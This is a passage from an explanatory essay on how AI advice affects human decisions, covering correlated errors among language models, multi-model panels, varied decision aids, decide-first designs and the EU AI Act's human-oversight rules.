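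When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 percentage points worse than ordinary advice. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its answer, presumably because people tend to get the same cases wrong as an AI does. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

This weakness affects how alike people's judgments become. Suppose the bank's officers judge 70% of applications correctly on their own, the model is right on 80%, and officers who see its recommendation switch at the rates in the table. Suppose also that all errors are independent apart from the model's influence.

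| | Officer alone | Ordinary advice | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the model is right | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Right when the model is wrong | 70% | 56% | 49% |
| Right overall | 70% | 75% | 83% |
| Error consistency (κ) between two decisions on the same case | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The tree keeps the officers' own judgments independent, but the bank's decisions share more errors than they would under ordinary advice because the model's judgment counts as a vote on every application. The bank would make fewer mistakes in total, but more of them would come from the model.

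The bank would at least have a record of what its officers thought before the model influenced them. For numerical estimates, it could average those first judgments and then add the model's figure once, with a weight that suits the group. With the hundred independent officers in the earlier algebra, this would keep the group's error near 1 instead of 3. With officers who share a bias, the best weight is about 0.42, and the group's error is about 3.9 whether the bank adds the model's figure once or each officer uses it.

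Part of the tree's advantage probably comes from the extra person rather than from independence, since ordinary advice used only one person per case. The tree's gain over advice was largest for the least accurate third of people (8 points, against 1.9 for the most accurate third), so Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for ties. However, nobody in these datasets knew that a colleague might decide the case, and an officer who does know may take less care.

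The tree also needs people who can do the task. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations. The tree was clearly better in 11 and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's answer was little better than chance.

### Asking several AIs

Someone who doubts one AI can ask others. *More Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment in which 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of cases, and participants were right on about 64% before seeing advice.

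In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one. With three AIs instead of one, accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. The difference for reoffending was not statistically significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

When all three AIs on a panel contradicted a person's correct first answer, people usually gave it up. They kept it only 21% of the time for questions about income, 32% for dating and 42% for reoffending. When one of the three AIs agreed with them, they kept it 60%, 65% and 75% of the time. Giving in to a unanimous panel is often sensible, since such a panel is more likely to be right. But these AIs were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent advisers.

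Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, studied the opposite problem, a good panel that looks unreliable because its advisers disagree. Under Condorcet's theorem, if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. But a larger panel is also more likely to split, with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the user sees a split in about 61%.

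If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel will be split more often than its majority is right. At 70% accuracy, this happens with 14 advisers. A user who treats every split as a failure would therefore reject a lot of good advice. Some loss of confidence is still justified, because the majority of those 14 advisers is right 93.8% of the time on average but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six.

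Unanimous advice can be more misleading than divided advice. Suppose a loan officer consults five models that are each right 80% of the time. If the models err independently, they all agree on about a third of applications and are wrong in about one in a thousand of those cases. If they are copies of one model, they always agree and are wrong one time in five. An officer who sees five matching recommendations can't tell from the screen which kind of panel produced them.

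### Whether different models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covered more than 350 models. On one set of tests, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more answer options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

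Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. This makes it harder to get an independent second opinion, because the models most worth consulting are also the most alike in their errors. Faults in the tests may explain part of the pattern. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models that all give the correct answer will be counted as sharing an error. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even independent models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random.

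Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. As with the pymetrics records, part of that gap may reflect real differences between applicants.

Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. On 400 pairs with a known correct choice, the models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

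effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models count as about 1.4 judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

People seem to be more independent of one another than AI models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 among three models from 2024, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people count as about 3.6 independent forecasters, while at 0.77 ten models count as about 1.3. Nearly all of the human range is above 0.11, the correlation at which advice neither helped nor harmed the group's average in the bank example. So if that example is realistic, shared advice would usually make groups of such forecasters more accurate, even though it makes their errors more alike.

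Including weaker models can make a panel more independent, but it often makes it less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small, downloadable models to a panel of six leading ones. The effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the three-model panel's 93.3%, because the small models were right only 66% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. Independent advisers seem to be worth adding when they are nearly as accurate as those already on the panel.

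Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to predict how a panel will do. Suppose two panels of three models each judge four applications.

| | Models that are wrong in panel A | Models that are wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | all three | none |
| Application 2 | the first | the first and second |
| Application 3 | the second | the first and third |
| Application 4 | the third | the second and third |

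In both panels, every model makes two mistakes and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But the majority is right on three applications in panel A and only one in panel B. Panel A also has an application that every model gets wrong, so no way of choosing among the models' answers could produce the right one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails on the same problem. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. The correlations between pairs of models implied a rate of only about 2.1%. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

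Even when some model has the right answer, it is hard to tell which one. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right. The majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some comparisons find less overlap. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the shortfalls of eight models across 62 tasks, but only 0.12 for Claude and Gemini. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. An employer that wants an independent second opinion therefore has to test the models it plans to use on the kinds of cases it handles.

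### Different aids for different people

People might also stay more independent if they didn't all receive the same help. In *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, Atwell and Twyman (2023) tested whether a crowd does better when its members choose their own decision aids, though none of the aids was an AI adviser. In one experiment, 947 people predicted the US inflation figure for November 2021 just before its release. The aids were a chart from a forecasting model, a statement by the Federal Reserve, and price trends for food, energy and other goods. In the other, people estimated how many sweets were in a bowl, with aids such as a picture of a larger bowl and its exact count.

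| Average estimate | Inflation (correct answer 6.8%) | Sweets (correct answer 488) |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5.1% | 313 |
| One aid, assigned at random | 8.7% | 430 |
| One aid, chosen by the person | 8.0% | 527 |
| One or more aids, chosen by the person | 7.8% | 536 |
| Everyone assigned the most accurate aid | 6.6% | 471 |

Crowds that chose their aids did better than crowds that received them at random, partly because their errors cancelled out. Among people who chose one aid for the sweets, those with the least helpful aid guessed far too low, which offset the high guesses of the others. Without these low guesses, the average would have been about 553 instead of 527. The benefit didn't come from people recognising the best aid, since only 18% of those who could choose one aid in the inflation experiment picked the Federal Reserve's statement.

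But the crowds in which everyone used the most accurate aid did even better. Using a variety of aids was therefore a good second choice, useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which aid is most accurate. A bank that has tested its models on past loans may know, but an investor choosing among chatbots probably doesn't.

In their "Borg" study, Fügener and his co-authors proposed personalising AI advice and reported that such measures worked well for individuals and for crowds. The algebra suggests that this would help more when the errors in the advice people receive are less correlated. Suppose the bank divides the hundred independent officers among three equally accurate models, and each officer moves halfway to their model's figure. If the models err independently, the error of the group's average falls from about 3 to 1.8. If the models' errors correlate at 0.77, it falls only to 2.8.

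The bank could do better by showing one model's figure to a random half of the officers, which would cut the group's error to about 1.7. The officers who don't see it would make less accurate estimates, and that matters if each officer decides separate loans. But the bank would also learn how the advice changes its officers' judgments, which is hard to do if everyone always sees it.

### Pointing to a problem or naming the answer

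AI advice can also leave more of the decision to the person. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues ran an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only told them that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

Naming a move and warning players that a moment was critical both improved play compared with no help. Naming the move helped more at that moment, but afterwards players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The warning made players think harder, and they also played better in the moves that followed. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a named move from the warning alone, while weaker players got less.

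A warning should preserve more variety than a recommended move, because two players can respond to it differently. The trainees in He's study, who saw an outline and a probability instead of a verdict, also made fairly independent mistakes. But Poulidis and colleagues measured how well people played, not how similarly, and their AI was almost always right. Warnings can also lead people to miss the same problems if everyone checks only the cases the AI flags.

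Other designs make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked some participants to decide first, made others wait for the advice, and showed it to a third group only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Another drawback appeared in Kokje's face-matching experiment, where people who had already decided also rejected more of the system's correct answers. An employer who makes people decide first could therefore get judgments that are more independent but less accurate.

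### The legal duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Under the current wording, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

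These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), partly because the technical standards for complying with the rules weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

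Article 14 treats overreliance as a problem for each overseer and doesn't require anyone to check whether different overseers make the same mistakes. Its closest rule to such a check covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is similar to the confirmation tree, but both people start from a match the system has already suggested, so the same resemblance could easily mislead them both.

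Green (2022) argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He says people mostly can't perform the oversight that such policies expect of them, so the policies give "a false sense of security" and let vendors and government agencies avoid responsibility for a faulty tool. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, then get democratic approval before adopting it.

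The AI Act names automation bias, which could be a first step towards tackling the causes of bad oversight without giving up on oversight itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find this inadequate because the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects how design and working conditions cause overreliance. They also find that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. Awareness may not be enough either, since a loan officer with a hundred applications to clear may know about automation bias but have no time to resist it.

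A better reply to Green is that people sometimes oversee algorithms well, as the judges in Dane County and the child protection workers in Allegheny County did, but most of the judges in Angelova's study did not. These results count against Green's general pessimism but support his demand for evidence, because nobody could have predicted from the judges' formal powers which court's oversight would work. An agency can collect much of that evidence by withholding the tool's output in a random share of cases, as the Dane County court did.
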